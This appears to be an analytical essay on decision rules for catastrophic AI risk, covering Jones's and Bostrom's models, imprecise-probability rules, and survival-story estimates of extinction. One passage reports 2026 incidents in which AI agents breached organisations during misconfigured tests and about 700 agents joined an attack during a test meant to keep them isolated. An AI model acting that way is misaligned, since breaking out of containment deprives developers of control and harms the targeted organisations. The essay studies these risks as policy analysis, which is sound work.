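In Jones's second model, people face the whole risk once, when they adopt the AI. Consumption would otherwise grow by 2% a year. With AI it grows by 10%, or in the extreme case becomes infinite immediately, which Jones calls a singularity. AI might also halve the death rate from 1% a year to 0.5%, which would raise life expectancy from 100 years to 200. Society should adopt the AI if the risk of extinction is below

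δ* = 1 − U₀/U₁

where U₀ is total welfare without AI and U₁ is total welfare if AI succeeds. If success would make the future twice as good, for example, the highest acceptable risk is 50%.

| What AI brings | γ = 1.01 | γ = 2 | γ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% growth | 35% | 4.9% | 1.9% |
| Infinite consumption | 93% | 7.1% | 2.6% |
| 10% growth and half the death rate | 57% | 29% | 26.5% |
| Infinite consumption and half the death rate | 95% | 30% | 27% |

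If γ is 2, infinite wealth is barely worth more than 10% growth. Infinite wealth would raise an average American's utility by a sixth, to its maximum, which would justify a one-in-seven risk. But ordinary growth of 2% would eventually bring people most of the way to that maximum, so the acceptable risk falls to one in fourteen, or 7.1%.

Longer life has a much larger effect because it has no such ceiling. In Jones's model, a second century of life is worth less than the first only because he discounts the future. Halving the death rate makes a life worth about a third more, which is enough by itself to justify a 25% risk. Jones describes the deaths AI might cause and the deaths it might prevent as being in the same units, since both change how long people can expect to live.

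The 29% therefore depends on the bold assumption that AI will double the human lifespan. It also depends on people having to choose between adopting AI now and never adopting it. Jones acknowledges that it may be best to wait while researchers lower the risk. He also notes that his model treats a 10% chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population, since each person faces the same chance of dying either way. Many people, certainly including Jonas, would think extinction much worse.

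### How much to spend on making AI safer

Jones's later paper assumes that AI is coming and asks how much of its income society should spend on reducing the danger. People spend money for about a decade and then face a single risk of extinction, which is lower if they have spent more. If s is the share of income they spend, the best choice satisfies

s/(1 − s) = effectiveness × risk × value of life

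Effectiveness is the percentage by which the risk falls when people spend 1% more, and the value of life is again measured in years of consumption. Jones first tries figures he considers low. If 1% more spending cuts the risk by 0.01%, the risk is 1% and a life is worth 180 years of consumption, the right-hand side is 0.01 × 0.01 × 180, or 1.8%. Society should then spend a little under 2% of its income.

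His full model gives a much higher figure. In his main case, the risk is 1%, spending could remove at most half of it, and spending a whole year's GDP would remove half of that removable part. The best choice is then to spend 15.8% of GDP every year, or 8.3% if the risk is 0.5%. The investment writer Klement reports two other cases in *Preventing the Terminator scenario*. The best share would be 5.9% if spending could remove only a fifth of the risk, and 29.5% if people also valued future generations.

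Jones also drew the uncertain inputs at random many times. The best share of GDP to spend averaged over 8%, and in most draws it was at least 1%. But with his main assumptions about effectiveness, Jones's equation implies that society should spend nothing if the risk is below about 0.24%, because even the first dollar would save too little.

The model's weakest input is the effectiveness of spending. Epidemiologists can study how well a lockdown slows a virus, but nobody has measured how much a given sum reduces the chance of extinction. The model makes a stronger case for spending more than for spending any particular share. Unless the danger is very small or money can do almost nothing about it, people who care only about their own lives have reason to spend a lot. Shulman and Thornley reach a similar conclusion about catastrophes in general in *Longtermism's Limited Role*, arguing that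 standard cost-benefit analysis already implies that governments should spend much more on preventing them.

Jones's two papers are compatible because they address different questions. One is about how much extinction risk to accept in exchange for a technology's benefits, and it can justify a risk of 29%. The other is about how much to spend on making the technology safer, and it supports spending a sixth of GDP to reduce a risk of 1%.

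### When to launch superintelligence

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argues that developing AI far more capable than people is more like risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition than like Russian roulette. The condition is ageing and disease, and about 170,000 people die every day. He considers only the interests of people alive now and leaves those of future generations for later work.

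His simplest model assumes that people have 40 years left on average, and that a successful superintelligence would keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, which would give them about 1,400 years. If launching it carries a risk x of killing everyone, it raises life expectancy as long as

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any risk below 97%. If success brought only 20 extra years, the limit would be 33%. People who care less about the distant future should also accept less risk. If they discount it by 3% a year, Bostrom's assumptions imply a limit of about 44%.

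These limits apply to a choice between launching now and never launching. Bostrom then allows society to wait while researchers make the system safer. He calculates the best delay, t*, as

t* = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r)/(m₀ − m₁)]

where p₀ is the risk today, r is the rate at which safety research reduces it, m₀ is the yearly chance of dying now (2.5%) and m₁ is the yearly chance after a successful launch (0.07%). If the expression in square brackets is 1 or less, society should launch at once.

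The formula weighs the risk of dying from the launch against the risk of dying before it. Suppose the launch risk is 20% and researchers remove a tenth of the remaining risk each year. At first, waiting lowers the risk at a rate of about 2.1 percentage points a year. It also exposes each person to a 2.5% chance per year of dying before the launch, but she loses the long life only if the launch would have worked, which is about 80% likely. The expected loss from waiting is therefore about 80% of 2.5%, or 2 points a year. This is slightly less than the reduction in risk, so a short wait is worthwhile, and the best delay is about eight months.

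The table gives the best delays from *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* when researchers remove a tenth of the remaining risk each year. Each row adds one assumption to those in the row above.

| Assumption | Risk today: 20% | Risk today: 50% | Risk today: 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| All years count equally | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| People discount the future by 3% a year | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 15.8 years |
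| Life after the launch is also twice as good | None | 6.7 years | 11.1 years |
| Extra years of life also lose some value as they add up | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 12.5 years |

The formula also implies that the acceptable risk depends on how quickly researchers reduce it. If all years count equally and researchers remove a tenth of the remaining risk each year, society should launch once the risk falls to about 19%. If they remove half each year, society should wait until the risk is about 3%. If they remove only 1% each year, society should launch at 69%, because waiting reduces the risk so little. A careless developer could therefore make a very dangerous launch look reasonable by neglecting safety research.

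Bostrom doubts that progress on safety would be steady. He expects researchers to learn most just after they have a powerful system to study but before anyone has deployed it widely. In his more detailed models, the best plan is often to reach that stage quickly and then pause for a few months or years. He summarizes this as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He also warns that a badly run pause could move the work to less careful countries or the military, or turn into a permanent ban. For such reasons, he says his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy.

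Bostrom observes that old, sick and poor people have the most to gain from an early launch, so a society that gives priority to the worse off should wait less. Someone could reply that a person who reaches about 70 has had a full life and gains little from more years. Bostrom accepts that this view would justify much longer delays, but he thinks its supporters mistake the miseries of old age for a lack of value in living longer. He seems right, since few people who were still healthy at 70 would think it a good time to die.

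A different weakness of the surgery analogy is that a patient risks only her own life and consents to it, while nobody has asked most of humanity about superintelligence. In *Full speed ahead*, the mathematician Haggstrom reads Bostrom as mostly in favour of rushing ahead and calls that position abhorrent in present circumstances.

### Whether future generations count

Much of the disagreement comes from differences in whose lives the models count. A 50-year delay would be terrible for people alive now, since at today's death rate about 70% of them would die before it ended. It matters much less to humanity as a whole. Fifty years is 0.5% of 10,000 years, so if humanity could survive that long and every year counts equally, the delay is worthwhile if it reduces extinction risk by more than half a percentage point. Bostrom himself showed in 2003 that very long delays can be best for someone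 who counts everyone who might ever live.

Binder (2021) found the same gap between selfish and impartial choices in an earlier model, *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk*. Binder was surprised by how easily a risk of a few percent could be a reasonable gamble for humanity. Selfish people who want to survive should accept even more risk. Binder therefore worries that spreading safety techniques won't always reduce the danger, since selfish developers might respond by launching sooner.

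Jones's results seem to point the other way. When he gives more weight to the future, the highest risk worth taking for infinite consumption falls from 7.1% to 3.1% if γ is 2 and lifespans stay the same. But if AI also halves the death rate, the same change raises the highest acceptable risk from 30% to 91%, because future people would live longer too and their extra years count for much more. Part of this increase comes from assuming a constant birth rate, which makes the population grow faster forever when fewer people die. In a simpler example with a fixed number of births, Jones finds that doubling the lifespan justifies a risk of up to 50%.

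The 91% depends even more on the assumption that the choice is now or never. If society could wait a century and then adopt the same medicine at lower risk, nearly all future people would still live longer, so counting them would be a reason to wait. Counting future generations therefore supports a large gamble only if humanity has no safer way to get the same benefits.

Giving future people full weight can also demand too much of people alive now. Shulman and Thornley point out that one well-known argument based on future people's interests would require reducing the risk of extinction even if the present generation had to make extreme sacrifices. They conclude that a democratic government can't base its policy on such an argument, and recommend ordinary cost-benefit analysis instead.

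### Precise answers from guessed inputs

All these calculations depend on numbers that nobody knows. Jones calls his yearly risks of 1% and 2% "completely made up", yet if γ is 1, the first justifies using AI for 40 years and the second justifies shutting it down immediately. A column in the Indian newspaper DT Next described the extinction risks in his later paper as "estimates, or guesstimates", and Jones told Gilson (2026) in an interview that he couldn't give exactly the right number. Bostrom reports results for seven risks between 1% and 99% rather than choosing one.

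The calculations can also be wrong. Houlden (2024), in an extension of *The AI Dilemma*, calculated how long society should pause before deploying AI, and later found an error in his code that had kept it from finding the best answers. The corrected results supported a pause in cases where the original results had not.

Defenders of modelling can reply that people who decide without a model make the same guesses without writing them down, because banning or allowing a technology implies a view about whether the risk is above the break-even probability. A model doesn't improve the guesses, and a figure such as 15.8% of GDP can look much more certain than the assumptions behind it. But writing the guesses down lets other people find out which ones matter.

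In Jones's second model, if AI halves the death rate, raising γ from 2 to 3 lowers the acceptable risk only from 29% to 26.5%. If AI doesn't extend life, the acceptable risk is below 5% in both cases. A government using this model should therefore worry less about the exact value of γ than about whether it needs the dangerous system to get the medical benefits. Bostrom allows that less advanced AI, or medical research without AI, might produce treatments for ageing. If so, people could have most of the extra years without taking the risk, and Jones's figures would justify a risk of only a few percent for the added wealth.

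## Choosing when only a range of probabilities is known

Jones and Bostrom ran their models with one probability at a time. When experts can agree only on a range for p, maximin doesn't use the range, and expected-value reasoning may require someone to pick a single value from it. Decision theorists have proposed several rules that use the range itself.

Some philosophers think a range of probabilities can be the right state of belief even after careful thought. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) uses the example of how strongly you should believe that the world will have warmed by more than four degrees by 2080. It is hard to justify answering 0.75 rather than 0.75001. The entry suggests picturing your beliefs as a committee whose members each have a precise probability. The members agree when the evidence is good, as it is for a coin that people have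 tossed thousands of times. When the evidence is thin, they differ, and a single figure would be more precise than the evidence supports.

### Judging each option by its lowest expected value

The *maximin expected utility* rule finds each option's lowest expected utility across the range of probabilities, then picks the option for which this is highest. Decision theorists also call it Γ-maximin (gamma-maximin). The table applies the rule to the three-option example, treating the payoffs as utilities.

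| Option | Lowest, if p is 0.1% to 5% | Highest, if p is 0.1% to 5% | Lowest, if p is 0.1% to 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deploy | −405 | 89.9 | −910 |
| Deploy with safeguards | **26** | 78.9 | −28 |
| Forgo | 0 | 0 | **0** |

If p is at most 5%, the society uses safeguards under this rule but forgoes the technology under plain maximin. If the range extends to 10%, it forgoes the technology under both rules. Stewart (2025), in *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability*, points out that the rule gives the same answer as maximin when no probability can be ruled out, and the same answer as expected utility when the range shrinks to a single point. Between these extremes, the evidence determines how close the society comes to each approach.

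Both risky options get worse as p rises, so in this example the society acts as though p were at the top of the range. That changes when forgoing the technology is also risky. Suppose, as in the earlier pandemic example, that there is a chance q of a pandemic that only this technology could stop, and that would mean a loss of 10,000 if the society had forgone it. If p may be as high as 10% and q as high as 1%, the lowest expected value is −100 for forgoing and −28 for safeguards, so the society uses safeguards. Because maximin expected utility takes account of how likely each disaster might be, it can separate the options even when the safeguards might fail too, which maximin couldn't do.

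Many people's choices seem to fit maximin expected utility. In a problem devised by Daniel Ellsberg, an urn holds 30 red marbles and 60 others that are blue or yellow in unknown proportions. Many people would rather bet on red than on blue, but they would also rather bet against red than against blue. No single set of probabilities explains both choices, since the first implies that red is more likely than blue and the second that it is less likely. Maximin expected utility explains both, because it compares the bets by their lowest possible chance of winning. A bet on red has a chance of exactly one third, while a bet on blue could have no chance. A bet against red has a chance of exactly two thirds, while a bet against blue could have a chance as low as one third. The evidence is disputed, however. Some experiments find this pattern less often than others, and people may just suspect that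 whoever offers the bet has fixed the urn.

In 1989 the economists Gilboa and Schmeidler proved that a person chooses as if by maximin expected utility, with some set of probabilities, if and only if their preferences meet a short list of conditions. Two of these concern mixtures of options. Expected utility theory requires that someone who prefers one option to another still prefers it after each is mixed with the same third option. Gilboa and Schmeidler require this only when the third option has a guaranteed payoff. They also require that someone who is indifferent between two uncertain options likes a mixture of them at least as much as either one, since a mixture can hedge one against the other. The remaining conditions are standard.

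The new theorem weakens the argument that a consistent regulator must have one definite value for p, because a regulator can meet reasonable consistency conditions without one. It shows that such a regulator acts as if p lay within some range but, like the older theorems, it doesn't show which values of p the evidence supports.

### Mixing the best and the worst, or ruling out only what is never best

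Looking only at the bottom of the range may seem too pessimistic. The *Hurwicz rule*, named after the economist Leonid Hurwicz, scores each option by a weighted average of its best and worst results, which here are its highest and lowest expected values. The chooser sets the weight on the worst. If p is between 0.1% and 5%, the society uses safeguards if it gives the worst case a weight above about 2.5%. If p may be as high as 10%, it forgoes the technology only if that weight is above about 74%.

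In this example, choosing the weight amounts to choosing a value for p. If the range is 0.1% to 10%, a weight of 74% on the upper end gives a p of 7.4%, the break-even point between using safeguards and forgoing the technology. The rule therefore leads to the same choices as maximizing expected value with a p that reflects the society's pessimism as well as its evidence. Two officials with the same evidence can defend different weights, so the resulting p is less precise than it sounds.

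A more permissive rule, which the philosopher Isaac Levi defended under the name *E-admissibility*, keeps every option that has the highest expected value at some probability in the range. If p is between 0.1% and 5%, deploying without safeguards is best below 0.22% and deploying with them is best above it, so both are permissible. Forgoing the technology is never best in that range, so the society rules it out. If the range extends to 10%, all three options are permissible.

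The society might instead drop an option only when some single alternative beats it at every probability in the range. Schervish, Seidenfeld and colleagues contrast this test, known as maximality, with Levi's in *Extensions of Expected Utility Theory and Some Limitations of Pairwise Comparisons*. Suppose the society could also choose cheap safeguards that lower the benefit to 85 and limit the loss to 5,000. At 0.1%, they do slightly better than full safeguards, and at 5% they do much better than none, so neither alternative beats them throughout the range. Because maximality compares options only in pairs, it keeps the cheap safeguards, even though one of the two alternatives does better at every value of p.

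Levi's rule often leaves more than one option, and critics consider it too permissive. Its defenders can reply that two options may be impossible to rank without being equally good. If they were equally good, a small improvement to one would make it better than the other. But when p is between 0.1% and 5%, adding one unit to the payoff of safeguards still leaves unprotected deployment best at the bottom of the range. The evidence doesn't settle the choice, and the rule reflects this. However, a government still has to choose, and the rule gives it no reason to prefer safeguards to unprotected deployment.

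### Who decides where the range ends

Under maximin expected utility, the choice can depend on one end of the range. The society uses safeguards if the highest credible value of p is 7.3% and forgoes the technology if it is 7.5%. Expected value has the same sharp threshold, but a single high estimate affects it less. Suppose twenty experts put p at 1% and one puts it at 10%. The average is about 1.4%, which favours safeguards, but the range extends to 10%, which under maximin favours forgoing the technology. One pessimist can therefore decide the outcome under maximin, as can whoever chooses the experts.

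The pessimist may be right, and averaging can hide a serious warning, which is a good reason to examine the pessimist's evidence. But if that evidence is weak, officials should be able to give it less weight without declaring the 10% figure impossible.

Under minimax regret, the choice depends on both ends of the range. Dominitz and Manski (2026), in *Decision Theory with Degree of Membership in the State Space*, illustrate this with a doctor who must choose between monitoring a patient and treating an illness aggressively. Suppose monitoring is worth 1 if the patient is well and 0 if she is ill, while treatment is worth 0.9 either way because of its side effects. Treatment is then better if the chance of illness is above 10%, but the doctor knows only that it is between 2% and 12%. Under maximin expected utility he chooses treatment, because the expected value of monitoring could be as low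 as 0.88. Under minimax regret he chooses monitoring, because it could be worse than treatment by at most 0.02, while treatment could be worse than monitoring by as much as 0.08. With two options like these, minimax regret means comparing the midpoint of the range, here 7%, with the break-even probability of 10%.

In the three-option example, if the bottom of the range is 0.1%, a society that follows minimax regret keeps using safeguards until the top reaches about 15.7%. One pessimist sways the choice less easily, but an optimist who lowers the bottom of the range can now influence it too.

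### Refusing free information

Maximin expected utility can also give people a reason to avoid learning something. Suppose everyone agrees that p is 5%, so the society plans to use safeguards, with an expected value of 26. A free test will show red or green, each with a probability of 50%, but nobody knows how the colour is related to the danger. The technology might be dangerous only if the test shows red, or only if it shows green, or the colour might mean nothing. After either result, p could be anywhere from 0% to 10%. The lowest expected value of safeguards falls to −28, so the society forgoes the technology whichever colour appears. It can foresee this, so it should be willing to sacrifice up to 26 units of value to prevent the test.

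Someone who maximises expected value never has to do this, because she can always ignore a free test. A defender of maximin expected utility could say that society should judge whole plans in advance and then stick to the best one. The plan to use safeguards regardless of the colour is worth 26, so a society that commits to it has no reason to avoid the test. Dominitz and Manski trace the idea of judging procedures before seeing the data to the statistician Abraham Wald. They also report the usual objection that, once people have seen the data, it seems unreasonable to judge a decision by what they would have done with data that never appeared. A government may also be unable to make its successors keep to the plan.

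A simpler reply is that the range should never have widened. If nobody knows what red means, seeing it is a poor reason to give up an agreed figure of 5%. This seems right about the example, but real evidence is rarely either fully understood or meaningless. A laboratory result from animals could mean that the risk to humans is higher or lower, and researchers can reasonably become less certain after seeing it. Officials should probably use the rule to set a policy in advance, including what they will do after each possible result, instead of applying it afresh whenever a report arrives.

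The philosopher Adam Elga raised a related problem about choices made in sequence. His example used bets, but a farmer's choice of crops can also illustrate it. Suppose she thinks the chance of a wet year is between 10% and 80%. One crop gains 15 in a dry year and loses 10 in a wet one, and another does the reverse. If she judges each crop separately by its lowest expected value, which is −5 for the first and −7.5 for the second, she plants neither. Planting both would have gained her 5 in any weather.

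Elga concluded that rational people need precise probabilities. In a reply, Chandler showed that a slightly weaker version of Elga's requirement is compatible with at least one kind of imprecise model, though not all. The farmer can avoid her mistake by looking ahead, since the first crop is risky on its own but planting both guarantees a gain. Regulators who review each technology separately may not notice that one would compensate for the failure of another.

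### Precaution without a complete ranking

All the rules so far let benefits count against a risk of catastrophe, which many advocates of precaution resist. Peterson argued that even a weak precautionary rule conflicts with reasonable conditions on choice. Boyer-Kassem replied that Peterson wrongly assumed an exact exchange rate between fatal and ordinary outcomes. Stewart shows that the conflict remains without that assumption.

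Stewart asks only which options are acceptable in a given choice, without ranking them. At least one must be acceptable, but two acceptable options need not be equally good, or even comparable. Stewart also doesn't assume that people can always say which of two events is more likely. This approach allows for deep uncertainty, where people lack definite probabilities, and for incommensurability, where they can't compare the values at stake.

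The precautionary condition concerns two options that could each lead to one catastrophic outcome, where neither catastrophe is preferable to the other and neither is negligibly unlikely. If one option is sufficiently more likely to cause its catastrophe, it is not acceptable when the other is available. Stewart's trade-off condition is that there is at least one exception. Somewhere there must be two options with the same possible outcomes, only one of them catastrophic and none negligibly unlikely, where the riskier option is still acceptable. For example, suppose that 2% is sufficiently more likely than 1%:

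| Option | Catastrophe | Small benefit | Great benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious programme | 1% | 98% | 1% |
| Bold programme | 2% | 1% | 97% |

The precautionary condition rules out the bold programme no matter how great its benefit, so anyone who finds the programme acceptable, even without preferring it, must reject the condition.

The proof takes only a few lines, because the second condition asserts that the first has an exception. The theorem makes one defence of precaution much harder, though it doesn't prove that precaution is irrational. Advocates can't escape the conflict by saying that catastrophes and ordinary benefits are incomparable, since the theorem doesn't require anyone to compare them. They have to say either that no benefit could make the riskier option acceptable, or that what counts as "sufficiently more likely" depends on the benefits. Stewart suggests a version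 of the second answer, in which the difference is sufficient only when it also gives the riskier option a lower minimum expected utility. That seems the better choice, although it makes precaution depend on trade-offs.

Stewart's other theorem concerns a stricter principle, under which an option is unacceptable if it is more likely than another to end in catastrophe, and two options with the same chance of catastrophe are both acceptable. Suppose one option has a 2% chance of killing a billion people and a 1% chance of killing everyone, while a second has these chances reversed. Both have a 3% chance of catastrophe, so the principle permits both, even though the second is plainly worse. Advocates can fix this fairly easily by distinguishing between catastrophes of different sizes, but they then have to say how much worse one is than another.

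Stewart proposes a two-step rule that applies trade-offs first and then precaution. People keep the options that are best at some probability in the range, then choose from those the one with the highest minimum expected utility. This gives the same results as maximin expected utility in the three-option example, but differs when maximin expected utility would select an option that is never best. If the farmer has only one field, under maximin expected utility she leaves it empty, although at every chance of rain at least one crop has an expected value of 2.5 or more. Under the two-step rule, she eliminates the empty field and plants the dry-weather crop, whose lowest expected value is −5.

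The philosopher Paul Bartha and his co-authors reverse the order, so that people first avoid catastrophe and then maximise expected utility. Stewart expects committed advocates of precaution to prefer this order. Either order can seem too rigid, since a huge advantage on the second test never makes up for a tiny disadvantage on the first. Stewart knows of no precise and coherent rule that avoids this problem while keeping both kinds of reasoning.

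### Outcomes nobody has foreseen

All of these rules assume that people can list the possible outcomes, at least roughly. Dominitz and Manski try to relax this assumption. Ordinary decision theory treats each state of the world as either possible or not, whereas they give each state a *degree of membership* between 0 and 1, which measures how far it belongs on the list of possible states. Unlike probabilities, these degrees need not add up to 1, so a planner can take one climate model more seriously without taking the others less seriously.

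They then multiply the payoffs in each state by its degree of membership and adapt three familiar rules. When the degrees have a finite sum, adding up the weighted payoffs leads to the same choices as expected value, because dividing each degree by that sum turns it into a probability. Weighted minimax regret is more distinctive. An implausible state must involve a larger regret to affect the choice, so officials can give a lone pessimist's view less weight without ignoring it.

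Dominitz and Manski set weighted maximin aside because it can give absurd results. An implausible state gets a small weight, which shrinks its gains, so it can count as the worst case even when its outcomes are excellent. If every payoff is positive, a state with a weight of zero makes every option's worst weighted payoff zero, and the rule can't choose between them.

They also make room for a residual state, a catch-all for whatever nobody has thought of. The idea of such a state is older, but no one can know its payoffs. Some economists had proposed assigning probabilities to them, whereas Dominitz and Manski assume only that the difference between two options lies within known bounds. Call the residual state's degree of membership m. Suppose the risky option does better in the states people have listed, but that in the residual state the safe option would be better by at least L and at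 most U, where L is not negative. The conditions for choosing the safe option are then:

- Under the weighted sum, m × L must be at least as large as the risky option's total weighted advantage in the listed states.
- Under weighted minimax regret, m × U must be at least as large as the greatest weighted regret from choosing the safe option in any listed state.

Suppose the society is choosing between safeguards and forgoing, and assigns a membership of 0.95 to the safe state and 0.05 to the dangerous state. The weighted advantage of safeguards is 26, and the greatest weighted regret from forgoing is 0.95 × 80, or 76. If an unforeseen outcome would make forgoing better by 200 to 2,000 units, the choice depends on m as follows.

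| Rule | Use safeguards | No definite answer | Forgo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | m below 0.013 | m from 0.013 to 0.13 | m above 0.13 |
| Weighted minimax regret | m below 0.038 | — | m above 0.038 |

The possibility of surprises therefore justifies precaution only if the surprises would be bad enough for the risky option and people take them seriously enough. Dominitz and Manski borrow the idea of a risky option "subject to unfavorable surprises" from the economists Simon Grant and John Quiggin. They suggest it may fit climate change, where people fear that warming could exceed every existing forecast. Cutting emissions quickly might then be the safe option, and cutting them gradually the risky one.

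The picture fits less well when forgoing a technology could also bring surprises, such as a disease that only the technology could have cured. Suppose the unforeseen outcome could make forgoing better by up to 2,000 units or worse by up to 3,000. Forgoing then can't be the best option under the weighted sum, because the surprise might make the technology the better choice. It can't be the best option under weighted minimax regret either, because its possible regret in the residual state is always larger than that of safeguards. This is Manson's objection with limits on the size of the imagined disasters.

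Officials also have to supply m, and it is hard to see how they could estimate the membership of a state that nobody can describe. Dominitz and Manski admit this difficulty and plan to ask real decision-makers whether they can assign these numbers. Officials may find the bounds easier to judge, since they can tell that a surprise from a new microbe would probably do less damage in a sealed laboratory than in the open air.

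## Which approach suits advanced AI

Gardiner would apply maximin to a threat if it is realistic, its worst outcome is unacceptable, nobody has reliable probabilities for it, and people care little for the gains they would give up to avoid it. Human extinction is clearly unacceptable. The other three conditions are harder to judge for advanced AI, and much of the policy disagreement comes from them.

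### Whether the threat is realistic

Many AI researchers think the technology could cause a disaster on that scale. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024) reports a survey of 2,778 of them. Depending on the wording of the question, between 38% and 51% gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as human extinction. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (Druzin, Boute and Ramsden, 2025) cites a 2022 survey in which over a third of researchers thought AI could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. Others think the danger is remote. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) cites the computer scientist Yann LeCun, who put the chance below 1%. However, people who are good at building AI aren't necessarily good at predicting its effects decades from now.

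In 2026, AI agents also accessed real systems without authorisation. Anthropic disclosed in July that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests. In August, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported that about 700 OpenAI agents had joined an attack on the company Hugging Face during a test meant to keep them isolated.

These incidents are good evidence that AI systems can act outside the limits their developers set, and that developers may find out only afterwards. They are much weaker evidence about extinction. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, a 2026 failure-mode analysis, argues that research can show that AI can fail in particular ways without establishing how probable extinction is. Anyone who predicts extinction still has to explain how a failure would lead to a permanent catastrophe.

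Shue's test is whether a threat has a well-understood mechanism whose conditions are accumulating. Loss of control over individual AI systems comes close to passing, since companies keep giving more capable agents more to do. Extinction doesn't pass, because nobody understands how a loss of control could lead to everyone's death as well as scientists understand how an ice shelf melts. Gardiner asks only for a credible threat, and AI seems to meet that weaker standard.

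### Estimating the chance of extinction

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in 2024 that estimates of extinction risk from AI are too unreliable to guide policy. There are no past cases of extinction by AI to count, as an insurer counts fires, and no accepted theory to calculate the risk from, as an astronomer calculates an asteroid's path from the laws of physics. Forecasters have only their own judgment, and nobody can check how good it is about an event that has never happened. Narayanan and Kapoor also think a government shouldn't restrict people's freedom on the basis of a belief that a reasonable person could reject.

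Tokson (2024), in *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation*, replies that this principle would invalidate a great many existing laws. Governments have acted against pandemics and climate change without precise figures for the risk. He also thinks forecasters have more to go on than Narayanan and Kapoor allow, because each part of an extinction scenario has precedents:

- To judge whether anyone will build AI more capable than people, forecasters can look at the games and tests in which AI already does better than people.
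- To judge whether its goals would conflict with human ones, they can look at past failures, such as a system that was meant to sort data quickly and deleted it all.
- To judge whether the conflict would end in extinction, they can look at other species, which have died out at 100 to 1,000 times the earlier rate since humans came to dominate the planet.

Forecasters can then multiply the three probabilities to estimate the chance of extinction.

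These precedents make each step believable, but they don't show how likely it is. Many species have survived alongside humans, for example, and it isn't obvious whether humanity would be more like them or the species that died out. Tokson's claim that governments can act on rough estimates is more convincing. In a forecasting tournament held in 2022, the median AI expert gave a 3% chance of extinction from AI by 2100. The median superforecaster, someone with an unusually good record of prediction, gave 0.38%. Narayanan and Kapoor can fairly say that such a large disagreement makes both numbers suspect. But in the three-option example, safeguards are the best choice under either estimate, because both are between 0.22% and 7.4%.

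Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne approach the estimate from the other side, by asking how humanity might survive. They describe four "survival stories":

1. Scientists never manage to build extremely powerful AI.
2. Humanity bans it.
3. People build it, but its goals don't lead it to destroy them. This is alignment.
4. People reliably detect and disable any system that does have the goal of destroying them. This is oversight.

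Humanity is destroyed only if all four fail. Suppose each has a 50% chance of succeeding if the ones before it have failed. The chance of destruction is then 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 6.25%. "Destruction" here includes near-extinction and the loss of human autonomy, and the estimate covers a few thousand years, so it isn't directly comparable with estimates of extinction by 2100.

Because the model multiplies four probabilities, disagreements about each one compound. Someone who gives every story a 90% chance gets a total risk of 0.01%, while someone who gives every story a 10% chance gets about 66%. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne think the optimist is too confident, because companies are spending enormous sums on making AI more powerful, a ban would need worldwide agreement, powerful AI might compete with people for resources, and oversight would have to work almost perfectly for a very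 long time. Suppose there is a 20% chance that extremely powerful AI will one day exist. To keep the risk of destruction below 5%, the chance that alignment or oversight succeeds must then be more than 75%. That is a strong claim about untested methods, though not an absurd one.

In *What are the odds?*, Grossi (2025) objects that the stories overlap. If alignment fails, some methods of oversight fail too, because people would probably use AI to oversee AI, which works only if the overseeing AI is aligned. Grossi therefore lowers the chance that oversight succeeds from 50% to 25%, which raises the risk of destruction to 9.4%. A ban is also a crude form of oversight, and allowing for that raises the risk to 10.4%.

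Grossi thinks missing stories are a more serious problem. Adding a fifth story in which we survive, again with a 50% chance, halves the original risk to 3.1%. Adding four instead would cut it to 0.4%. Nobody knows how many stories people have overlooked, so he concludes that we probably can't give the risk a number or even a range.

| Assumption | Risk of destruction | Best option at that risk in the three-option example |
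|---|---|---|
| Each story has a 90% chance | 0.01% | Deploy |
| Each story has a 50% chance | 6.25% | Deploy with safeguards |
| The same, but oversight has a 25% chance | 9.4% | Forgo |
| Each story has a 50% chance, with a fifth story added | 3.1% | Deploy with safeguards |
| Each story has a 10% chance | 66% | Forgo |

The estimate also depends on how someone divides the question. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) uses four different probabilities: that transformative AI arrives, that it takes over, that it is misaligned, and that people can't correct it even if it is aligned. Doom follows if AI arrives, takes over, and has either of the last two faults. With a 50% chance at every step, the total is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.75, or about 19%, three times the figure from the survival stories. This is an old difficulty with the principle of insufficient reason. When every step gets even odds, the total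 reflects how someone divided the question rather than any evidence about AI.

The philosopher Leonard Dung suggests combining the two approaches. Someone who lists the ways humanity could survive will overestimate the risk if she forgets one, so Dung treats her estimate as an upper bound. A list of the ways humanity could be destroyed gives a lower bound for the same reason. If the lower bound is above the upper bound, at least one of the estimates must be wrong. This is a sensible way to get a range, but misjudged probabilities can also make the bounds wrong. Someone who overrates the chance of alignment will get an upper bound that is too low, however many ways to survive she lists.

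Sunstein sees no basis for saying whether the probability of horrific harm from AI within 50 years is 10%, 20%, 40% or 60%. He may be right that nobody can defend a single number, but a policy seldom depends on the exact number, and the models help people see what they would have to believe to put the risk very low or very high. AI therefore looks more like a case of bounded uncertainty, with wide and disputed bounds, than a case where people know nothing about the probability.

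### What people would give up

Sunstein thinks AI fails Gardiner's condition about gains, because eliminating its worst cases would mean losing extraordinary benefits in money, health and safety. He is probably right about AI as a whole, so Gardiner's principle doesn't support giving up AI altogether.

Most proposals would require giving up much less than that. If a company spends three months testing a model before releasing it, people get the benefits three months later. A ban on superintelligence would leave existing AI in place, along with the medical research that uses it. People would lose the benefits that superintelligence could provide and safer methods could not. The models of Jones and Bostrom suggest that the size of this loss depends mostly on whether people need superintelligence to live much longer.

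Delaying AI can still lead to deaths it would have prevented. Bostrom counts 170,000 deaths a day, or roughly 0.75% of everyone alive each year. Even if AI would prevent all deaths from the day of its launch, a one-year delay would save more of the people now alive than it would lose if it cut the risk of extinction by more than about 0.75 percentage points. If AI would prevent only a tenth of deaths, a cut of 0.075 points would be enough. But researchers would have to use the year to make AI safer, because a delay that doesn't reduce the risk only adds deaths.

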